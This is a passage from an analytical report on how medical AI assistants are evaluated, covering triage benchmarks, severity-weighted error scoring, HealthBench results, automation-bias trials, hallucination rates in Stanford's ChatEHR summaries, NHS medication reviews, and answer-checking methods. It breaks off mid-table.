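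The 5.5% is not directly comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health because the illnesses, the models and the mix of obvious and subtle emergencies were all different. Three of the psychiatric test's authors work for Microsoft, one of them as a contractor. Microsoft develops a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study through a grant programme but did not run it.

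### Newer models

Later models still underestimate how urgently some patients need care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and reveals each patient's information in up to three steps. In the final test, the patient needed urgent care at 51 steps. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend it at 8 of these, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 10. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do reduced the failures to 5 and 7, respectively.

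The same instruction made both models recommend a doctor's visit more often when the patient didn't need one or hadn't yet given enough information. For GPT-5.5, this rate rose from 43% to 57%. A developer who measured only missed emergencies would see an improvement but not the many unnecessary appointments.

The most common mistake was failing to ask for missing information. When the right next step was to ask a question, the 11 models tested did so in only 19% of cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Without the instruction, their average accuracy was 59% on the last step of each case, when the patient had revealed everything, compared with 47% over all steps. The last steps also contained a different mix of cases, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

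*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are much lower than ChatGPT Health's 28 of 32 for asthma, but the questions were different, so the test doesn't show how the newer models would handle that patient.

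An assistant can also choose the right level of urgency but explain it badly. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that ChatGPT Health chose the right level in 84.6% of their cases, the best result in their comparison, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. A patient who checks the reasons before following the advice might reject a correct recommendation or remember an invented fact about their illness.

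Reassurance from other people can still affect the advice too. In the borderline cases of the January test, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3% without them, although nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a stronger effect when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ketoacidosis case without data: it chose the emergency department in all eight variants without such a remark, but in only one of eight with it.

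*SIM-UT* (2026) reports the same weakness in longer conversations between simulated patients and triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but lowered the urgency and ended the conversation when the patient played the symptom down without adding any medical facts. This weakens OpenAI's argument that a conversation is a fairer test, because further messages can also make the advice worse.

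In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) come closest to using real patient data. They turned 4,041 emergency-department visits from hospital records into simulated conversations. The model was given the patient's vital signs at the start but had to ask about symptoms, medications and much of the medical history. After ten questions, GPT-5.6 had obtained 66% of the facts the patient could have given, and Claude Fable 5 had obtained 64%. For medical history and medications, the figures were only 54% and 51%.

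A connected record often contains those missing facts. They seem useful, because a simple statistical program predicted the hospital's recorded urgency level more accurately as the conversation revealed more. It reached 59% accuracy by the tenth question, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

The urgency levels that hospitals record are also sometimes wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of cases, including 3.3% in which they rated the case as less urgent than it was. An assistant that always matched the record would repeat those mistakes.

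None of these tests let an assistant read a patient's own connected record. A direct test would present the same emergency twice, once with the record connected and once without, and let the assistant ask questions both times. Some records should include reassuring but irrelevant results, such as a normal blood test from last month for a patient whose asthma attack began this morning.

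## Is a more accurate assistant also a safer one?

Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 health questions. Assistant A gets 95% right and Assistant B gets 94%. One in five of A's errors is serious, such as telling a man with kidney disease that he can take ibuprofen. Only one in twenty of B's errors is serious.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 950 | 940 |
| Minor errors | 40 | 57 |
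| Serious errors | 10 | 3 |

B makes ten more errors than A but seven fewer serious ones. To compare the two, a hospital can use a severity-weighted error, which counts each mistake in proportion to the harm it could do. If a minor error counts as 1 and a serious one as *w*, A does worse than B when

$$40+10w>57+3w,\quad\text{or}\quad w>\tfrac{17}{7}\approx 2.4$$

So B is the safer choice if a serious error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a minor one. If the minor errors are things like a wrong visit date, few doctors would say the difference is smaller than that.

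Serious errors are also hard to count because they are rare. If A and B were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about 9% of the time. In a test of 200 questions, A would make about two serious errors and B would probably make one or none.

The share may be higher than one in five for some tasks. In the Finnish breast cancer records, the oncologist judged about three quarters of the best model's confirmed errors to be clinically significant.

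### Radiology questions with harm labels

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy and safety improve together. The study, called SaFE-Scale, used 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Before any model ran, a radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and labelled a third of them high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

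The researchers gave the questions to 34 publicly released models under six conditions. In one, the model received only the question. In another, it also received "clean evidence", a short explanation that the radiologist wrote knowing the correct answer. In a third, it received "conflicting evidence", which was the same explanation plus one distracting sentence that didn't change the correct answer. The other three conditions used passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The last column of the table can be worked out from the two before it.

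| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Very long prompt full of passages | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. The multi-step search gave more accurate answers than ordinary retrieval but slightly more high-risk errors. It also increased the share of answers that were wrong, risky and unchanged when the researchers asked again, from 5.7% to 8.0%. The very long prompt hardly changed accuracy and slightly reduced high-risk errors, but it took 50% longer than the question alone.

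The study's title makes a stronger claim than these averages support. The share of errors that were high-risk was between 40% and 47% in every condition, whereas it differs fourfold between assistants A and B. So accuracy was a fairly good guide to safety across the conditions.

Accuracy was a worse guide to safety when systems were about equally accurate. Wind and colleagues also had groups of three models vote on each answer. Without evidence, a group of mid-sized models got 27 of the 200 questions wrong, including 9 high-risk answers. A group of much larger models got 29 wrong, including 15 high-risk answers. The larger models were one percentage point less accurate but gave two thirds more high-risk answers.

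Extra computation helped very little. Eight of the models answered each question several times, usually 20, and the most common answer counted as the final one. When the models were given only the question, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. With ordinary retrieval, high-risk errors fell from 7.4% to 6.9%.

When the models were given only the question, 15 of the 200 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors. On one of these 15, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk answer. Asking again doesn't help much when a model consistently chooses the wrong option, and asking another model doesn't help if it chooses the same one.

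### Deployment and model family

Wind and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the condition and how much from the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen. The condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while family accounted for 9% and 8%. Most of the remaining variation was between models of the same family, which differ in size, among other things.

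They conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on the model's family. They also note that a hospital controls the evidence it gives the model, and advise against recording a model upgrade as a safety improvement until the hospital has measured it on its own cases.

The advice is sensible, but the percentages depend heavily on the two conditions in which someone who knew the answer wrote the evidence. Leaving out those two conditions would remove about 96% of the variation between conditions in high-risk errors, by a rough calculation from the averages. Wind and colleagues treat the clean evidence as an upper limit, since no hospital could supply it.

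Average accuracy differed by only 4.6 percentage points across the other four conditions. When models were given only the question, it differed by about 18 points between model families. For a hospital, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice among ordinary retrieval, a multi-step search and a longer prompt.

The labels are uncertain too. A second radiologist, who hadn't seen the original labels, agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and tended to call more options high-risk. Small differences, such as 9.6% versus 10.3%, might disappear if someone else labelled the options.

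### From radiology questions to patient records

For the man with the sore back, a prompt containing only his question and the specialist's line about his kidneys would resemble the clean evidence. Adding a note that ibuprofen helped his back would make the prompt resemble the conflicting evidence. SaFE-Scale gives some reason to expect that the first prompt would prevent many serious errors and that the second would bring a few back.

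The rates that Wind and colleagues measured can't predict how many errors an assistant will make when it reads patient records. The models in their study chose from four or five options, one of which was correct, so they couldn't leave a fact out of an answer, which is the most common failure with long records. They also didn't have to search a patient's notes or decide which of two dated entries still applied. Wind and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other clinical tasks.

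The labelling method is easier to transfer. For the woman's kidney question, a doctor could list likely wrong answers in advance and label each by risk, marking "your eGFR is stable" as high-risk and "your eGFR was 75 in March" as minor. A developer could then score every model on accuracy and harm. For free-text answers, someone would still have to match each answer to the list or judge it separately.

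### Scoring advice by its wording

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a cheaper method that needs no clinician to judge each answer. Software searches the answer for wording that could lead to harm if the reader acted on it:

- treatment orders, such as "stop" or "increase"
- statements that the patient must not do or take something
- doses
- urgency cues, including advice not to seek care
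- drugs with a high risk of harm, such as insulin and blood thinners
- claims that sound certain without support

Each phrase has a weight, which Doshi sets by hand. For instance, discouraging someone from seeking care weighs more than telling them to seek it urgently. The score for an answer is

$$\text{risk score}=\frac{\sum_p w_p\,n_p}{1+\ln(1+L)}$$

Here *w* is the weight of phrase *p*, *n* is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't, and *L* is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by a figure that grows slowly with length keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more phrases. Doshi also compares the embeddings of the question and answer to find risky advice that has little to do with the patient's question.

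Doshi tried this on three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old and fairly weak language model, with 200 synthetic patient questions. The table shows how many answers contained each kind of wording.

| | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment order | 13.5% | 2.5% | 31.0% |
| Prohibition | 27.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Urgency cue | 0.5% | 2.0% | 33.5% |
| Dose | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models clearly differed, but none gave a dose, so the test can't show how well the method handles doses. Scores also rose substantially when the prompt invited treatment advice.

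The main objection is that wording scored as risky can be good advice. One test question came from a patient who had had chest tightness and shortness of breath for several hours and asked whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room" would be good advice for that patient, but it would raise the score. The large model's many urgency cues may therefore be a good sign.

The opposite problem, a low score for a harmful answer, is worse. Suppose an assistant tells the man with kidney disease, "Do not take ibuprofen, because your kidney specialist told you to avoid it." If the prohibition has a weight of 2 and the answer is 15 tokens long, the answer scores 2 ÷ (1 + ln 16), or 0.53. The answer "Ibuprofen should be fine for your back" could damage his kidneys, but it would probably score 0 because it contains no order, dose or warning.

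Doshi acknowledges that the score doesn't measure correctness or detect hallucinations. The score could still help a developer decide which answers to check first, since a wrong dose usually matters more than a poorly worded definition of eGFR. But it could miss falsely reassuring answers, such as ChatGPT Health's answers telling the asthma patient to wait for an appointment.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

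OpenAI's two health benchmarks measure what an answer gets right. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign points to each criterion, with negative points for things a good answer should not do. A language model then checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

For the ibuprofen question, suppose a physician writes these criteria:

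- warns that ibuprofen is unsafe with his kidney disease: +10
- suggests a safer painkiller: +6
- explains the reason in plain language: +4
- gives a dangerously high dose of another painkiller: −10

An answer that gives only the warning earns 10 of 20 points, or 50%. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also gives the dangerous dose gets the same score, because it earns 20 points and loses 10. The points take severity into account, but several good features can still offset a serious error, so the total may not reveal it.

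The grading model is another source of error. The original HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as its grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help, and the model writes the next reply. According to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of ordinary answers are wrong.

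Long answers can meet more criteria just by covering more ground, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and shorter answers gain points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), corrected in September, gives these adjusted scores out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
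| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The older benchmark, HealthBench, barely separates these models. OpenAI thinks the differences between the best models' scores are close to being mostly noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical models published in November, dropped HealthBench because eight quite different models scored too close together.

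Results on HealthBench Professional also give some support to the idea that deployment matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians but 48.1 on its own, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. The product made a much bigger difference than the choice between the two models. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. But OpenAI built the benchmark and ran this comparison.

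### Accuracy and safety within one benchmark

A single score can't show whether the more accurate models were also safer. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria in HealthBench Professional by what they assess and ran the models again. These are the weighted shares of accuracy and safety criteria that five of them passed, without the adjustment for length:

| Model | Medical accuracy | Medical safety |
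|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.5% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.1% | 64.8% |

Of the ten models with published figures, the five most accurate were also the five safest, so much higher accuracy is a reason to expect a safer model. A difference of a point or two in accuracy is almost no guide to safety. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were almost equally accurate, but Astra did 6.9 percentage points better on safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was slightly more accurate than Qwen3.8 Max but clearly less safe.

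This also limits what falling error rates can show. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. That measure counts a wrong date and a wrong dose equally. The page also reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in other physicians' answers. This is more relevant to safety, though OpenAI doesn't give the rates.

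### Tests with a connected record

Neither HealthBench nor HealthBench Professional tests answers drawn from a patient's connected record. In both, the model gets its facts about the patient from the conversation, so a high score doesn't show whether it would find a line from a kidney specialist among 600 notes. When OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT in July, it said physicians had extensively tested the product with connected health data, but it published no results from those tests.

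PhysicianBench, another test in *InclusionMed*, does use patient records. The model works on 100 cases in an isolated system built on FHIR, where it has to find the patient's data, carry out a physician's instructions and document the work. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the cases and GPT-6 Astra 46%, although Astra had done better on the safety criteria in HealthBench Professional.

Most of the ten leading models failed least often at retrieving data. The median failure rate was 4.9% on retrieval checks, 12.8% on clinical reasoning and 17.4% on carrying out actions such as placing orders.

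A model completes a case only if it passes every check, so it can fail for a documentation flaw just as it can for a wrong drug order, and the completion rate doesn't measure how serious the errors were. The cases are also tasks for physicians, and the final selection in *InclusionMed* contains no test designed mainly for patients.

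## What happens when patients and clinicians use the answers?

A high benchmark score doesn't show that anyone will benefit from using a health assistant. A benchmark gives the model a complete question and scores its answer, but in real use, people decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. A patient may leave out a symptom, ask only about the illness she already suspects, or ignore good advice. Her doctor may accept a wrong answer because it sounds right.

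### People with and without a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

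The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases (odds 1.76 times as high).

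A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, so the share of right answers fell by about 26 percentage points while the participant and the model were talking. It fell by at least 34 more points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

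Even a correct suggestion was easy to overlook. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants had to choose among them without medical training, and only a slightly higher share of the conditions on their final lists, 38.7%, were relevant.

The participants weren't ill and had to learn their symptoms from a page. A real patient might describe symptoms better, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations behind. But more medical knowledge wouldn't help much with naming conditions, since the models already named them in 95% of cases on their own. Newer models would have to make the important point harder to miss and ask for missing details, and the ones in the triage tests by Hua and colleagues seldom asked.

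A connected record would fill only some of the gaps. It could supply an old diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention, but the student at the cinema has no long-term conditions, and his record would contain nothing about tonight's headache.

Developers cannot easily replace human participants with software. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The models' performance on a scenario also did not predict how well people would do on it. These differences are a reason to be careful with the triage tests that used simulated patients.

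### Leading questions

Several participants asked questions that already contained an answer, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model asked this tends to write about stress. Zuo (2026) studied longer consultations in which the patient favours one explanation, and concluded that rewording the prompt or adjusting the model's settings gave only limited protection.

Doctors ask leading questions too. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the kidney result suspects ibuprofen and asks, "Could ibuprofen explain this drop in eGFR?" The assistant can truthfully answer yes without searching for the emergency-room note about two days of vomiting, and the doctor then has no reason to look for it either.

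A 2026 review by W. Michael Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues, in Seugling's summary, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

Suppose a doctor and an assistant each miss the right diagnosis in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in only 1% of cases. If the doctor's wording leads the assistant into half of the doctor's mistakes, both miss it in 5%. The pair can even do worse than the doctor alone if the doctor sometimes gives up a correct diagnosis because the assistant suggested another.

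Brode advises doctors to form their own assessment before they consult the AI, and asks developers to build software that lets them do so. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a relevant randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

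The order did affect how much the physician and the AI agreed. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of exchanges when it had seen them first, but in only 3% when it went first. These figures come from just 58 exchanges, but they suggest that a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should write down a diagnosis and not show it to the AI.

### Planted errors

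*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) is the strongest recent experiment on automation bias, which means trusting a computer's suggestion too much. It is a randomised trial from Lahore, Pakistan.

The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of nerves and muscles. The planted advice was that she had ALS, which is fatal, and it cited results from a muscle test that the physicians had never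 been given.

Physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores were about 23 points lower on each of them. Real assistants are not wrong half the time, as this advice was. With one flawed answer in 20, the same effect would lower the average by only about one point, but the score for the patient who got the flawed answer would still be about 23 points lower.

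Every physician in the trial took the training course, so the trial can't show whether training made a difference. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) nevertheless concludes from it that training made none. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An older study of 457 US clinicians did measure how they performed without AI. Bihorac reports that their accuracy in diagnosing breathing failure fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased AI predictions. That study used a different kind of AI.

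Other doctors missed most of the invented facts they read. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations and did no better when the stakes were higher. More experienced doctors might catch more.

Writing down a judgement first takes little effort, but it may not be enough. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI's advice became steadily less reliable. Recording their own opinion first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

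### ChatEHR in daily use

The experiments used invented cases, but Stanford has monitored ChatEHR, its tool for answering questions about patient charts, on real ones. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people completed the training and used the tool in more than 23,000 sessions in the first three months. By July 2026, it had over 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

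About 30% of the requests were for summaries. Shah and colleagues monitored their quality with software that splits a summary into single claims and checks each one against the patient's record. The 719 summaries they checked had an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. A hallucination is a claim with no support in the record, such as a procedure nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, such as a lab value given as 5.0 when it is 3.5 in the record.

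Half of the summaries had two or more such errors. At those rates, the roughly 7,100 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in its first twelve weeks would have contained about 5,200 hallucinations and 11,400 inaccuracies. BRIE found that less than 1% of the facts in models' answers lacked support. A ChatEHR summary would need to contain nearly 300 facts to have an error rate that low. Errors were therefore probably more common in daily use than in the benchmark, although the two checks weren't identical.

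In a manual review of summaries from the pilot, most errors involved numbers, the order of events, who had done what, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. For example, a summary might present tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

User feedback is a poor substitute for this kind of check, because a doctor who hasn't read the chart can judge whether a summary is clear but not whether its dates are right. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and 72.6% of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive.

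In a separate Stanford pilot, eleven physicians received AI-written drafts of discharge summaries for their own patients to check for errors, and gave feedback on 100 of them. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that the physicians found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated most of the drafts harmless even without editing, and none as likely to cause severe harm.

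That hallucination rate is far below ChatEHR's. These were different summaries, and the doctors knew the patients, so the drafts may have been better. But the doctors may also have missed some hallucinations, as the junior clinicians did.

The doctors liked the drafts. They were free to ignore them, but according to Stanford University, they used them so readily that the researchers were surprised. The doctors felt that each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but logs from the record software suggested that it saved less.

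This matters for ChatEHR, because Shah and colleagues value the time it saves at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that every question saves ten minutes. They didn't try to quantify the benefit to patients, but they quote a user whose team couldn't identify a tumour after almost 70 stains of the tissue. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer. Such cases are plausible, but nobody has counted them or compared them with the cases in which a wrong summary misled someone.

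### Medication reviews on NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025, since published in *npj Digital Medicine*) examined whether a model's advice would suit the patient. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, the records of 277 real patients in north-west England and asked it to find unsafe prescriptions and propose changes. An experienced clinician then judged its output.

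The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it correctly identified every problem for only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right change for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, it was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. The 100% detection rate alone would overstate how close the model was to being ready for use.

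Wrong facts caused 14% of the failures. In most of the others, the model's facts about the drugs were right, but its advice didn't fit the patient's situation. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, which might suit a younger patient. Another patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model advised stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. The patient needed both to make up a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains.

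The records held only coded entries, without doctors' notes, so the reasons for some decisions may have been missing. Coded entries for the man with the sore back would also leave out the warning about his kidneys, which is only in a note.

The clinician expected that following the faulty advice without checking it would have caused no harm in 48.3% of the failures, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. In one failure, which could have caused severe harm, the model advised stopping verapamil at once without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate.

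Even in this evaluation, the clinician may have relied too much on the model, because they saw its output before judging each case. To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. Because its yes-or-no answers varied between runs, the researchers would have expected it to agree with the clinician in at most 87.8% of cases, but it agreed in 95.7%. They attribute the difference to the clinician seeing the model's answers first. The true share of fully correct reviews may therefore be below 46.9%.

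### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of 98 patients who used it before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up in detail.

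Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched the screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk, if the conversation seriously upset the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The transcript and a summary then went to the clinician handling the appointment, who wasn't always the patient's regular one.

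No physician stopped a chat. This is encouraging, but even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching the chats corrected or added to as many as six of them. One physician had to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and another corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future. The study therefore tested AMIE with a doctor at hand, which patients at home wouldn't have.

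AMIE worked only from what patients typed, without access to their medical records. Its list of possible diagnoses still included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's and the clinicians' about equally. They found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective, perhaps partly because the clinicians had the record and could examine the patient.

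Clinicians who read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. In another 16 visits, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read it.

Google announced the study under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Google's parent company paid for it. In February, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the US provider Included Health that would compare Google's AI with standard practice.

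### Records and health outcomes

In an earlier trial, summarised by Normand and colleagues, Korom and colleagues built a GPT-4o tool into the record software of 15 clinics in Nairobi as a safety net for clinicians. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers found no case in which its advice caused harm. But patients' own reports of their health afterwards differed only modestly between the two groups, and the difference was not statistically significant.

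| Study | Did the AI use patients' records? | Did the study measure health outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | No, written scenarios | No, the participants weren't ill |
| Qazi and colleagues | No, written cases | No |
| ChatEHR | Yes | No, only use, errors and estimated savings |
| Stanford discharge summaries | Yes | No, doctors rated possible harm |
| NHS medication reviews | Yes, coded entries only | No, a clinician rated possible harm |
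| AMIE | No | No, only diagnoses and opinions |
| Nairobi clinics | Built into the record software | Yes, short-term reports from patients |

The errors could still have been important despite the Nairobi result. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so a tool can prevent many mistakes with little change in how patients feel soon afterwards. The Nairobi tool also advised clinicians, and none of the seven studies followed what happened to members of the public who asked questions about their own connected records, as Health in ChatGPT allows.

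## Which checks outside the prompt catch wrong answers?

A check outside the prompt is a separate step in which ordinary software, a second model or a person can stop or change the model's answer. It can block a wrong answer, whereas a prompt instruction to cite sources or abstain only makes a good answer more likely. But each check covers only some of the stages where errors can arise, so an answer can pass it and still be wrong.

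### Bad readings and outdated lists

For watch data, the developer can set a minimum signal quality. One common method compares the shape of each pulse in the light signal with the average pulse in the same burst. If they differ too much, the software drops the reading or marks it as unreliable.

A strict limit discards many readings from exercise, when the wrist moves most. To choose a limit, the developer can have people wear both the watch and a chest strap, then compare limits by the share of readings kept and the average error. For Guardian Angel, this test would show whether the roughly 300 readings that the conventional program rejected were worth keeping.

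For medications, the simplest check is to ask the user. Health in ChatGPT asks people to review their list after they connect a source, but the list can go out of date within months. Asking again when the drug matters is safer: "Your record lists ibuprofen. Do you still take it?" This can't help with things the patient doesn't know, such as the kidney diagnosis that the man with the sore back has forgotten.

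AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note, can also put new errors into the record. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a scribe that wrote "Continue tacrolimus" when the patient was to stop the drug, which suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medications. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes about telephone calls, a mistake that only someone who knows what happened can catch.

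### Whether the right note reaches the model

A developer can test note selection without reading any answers. For each test question, someone records which note contains the fact needed to answer it, and the software logs whether that note reached the prompt. If it did for 170 of 200 questions, the model probably can't answer the other 30 from the record, however good it is.

Test questions that need several notes are harder to pass. If each note independently has a 90% chance of reaching the prompt, all four notes for a question will arrive only 66% of the time. The questions should also use patients' words, which often differ from those in the notes. Hospitals can update the questions using recent admissions, as Cahoon and colleagues did for BRIE.

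### Statement-by-statement checking

A check for reading errors has to compare the answer with the record. Matching the numbers isn't enough, since a false sentence can contain only correct ones. Statement-by-statement checking compares meaning as well. It works like this:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims.
2. For each claim, the software retrieves the entries in the record most likely to confirm or refute it.
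3. A model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record.
4. The software keeps the supported claims, and either has a model rewrite the others or withholds them.
5. If a model has rewritten anything, the check runs again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the assistant tells the woman, "Your eGFR has risen from 58 in March to 74 now. Your record lists ibuprofen, which you started in May."

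| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Her eGFR was 58 in March | 74 in March | Contradicted |
| Her eGFR is now 74 | 58 last week | Contradicted |
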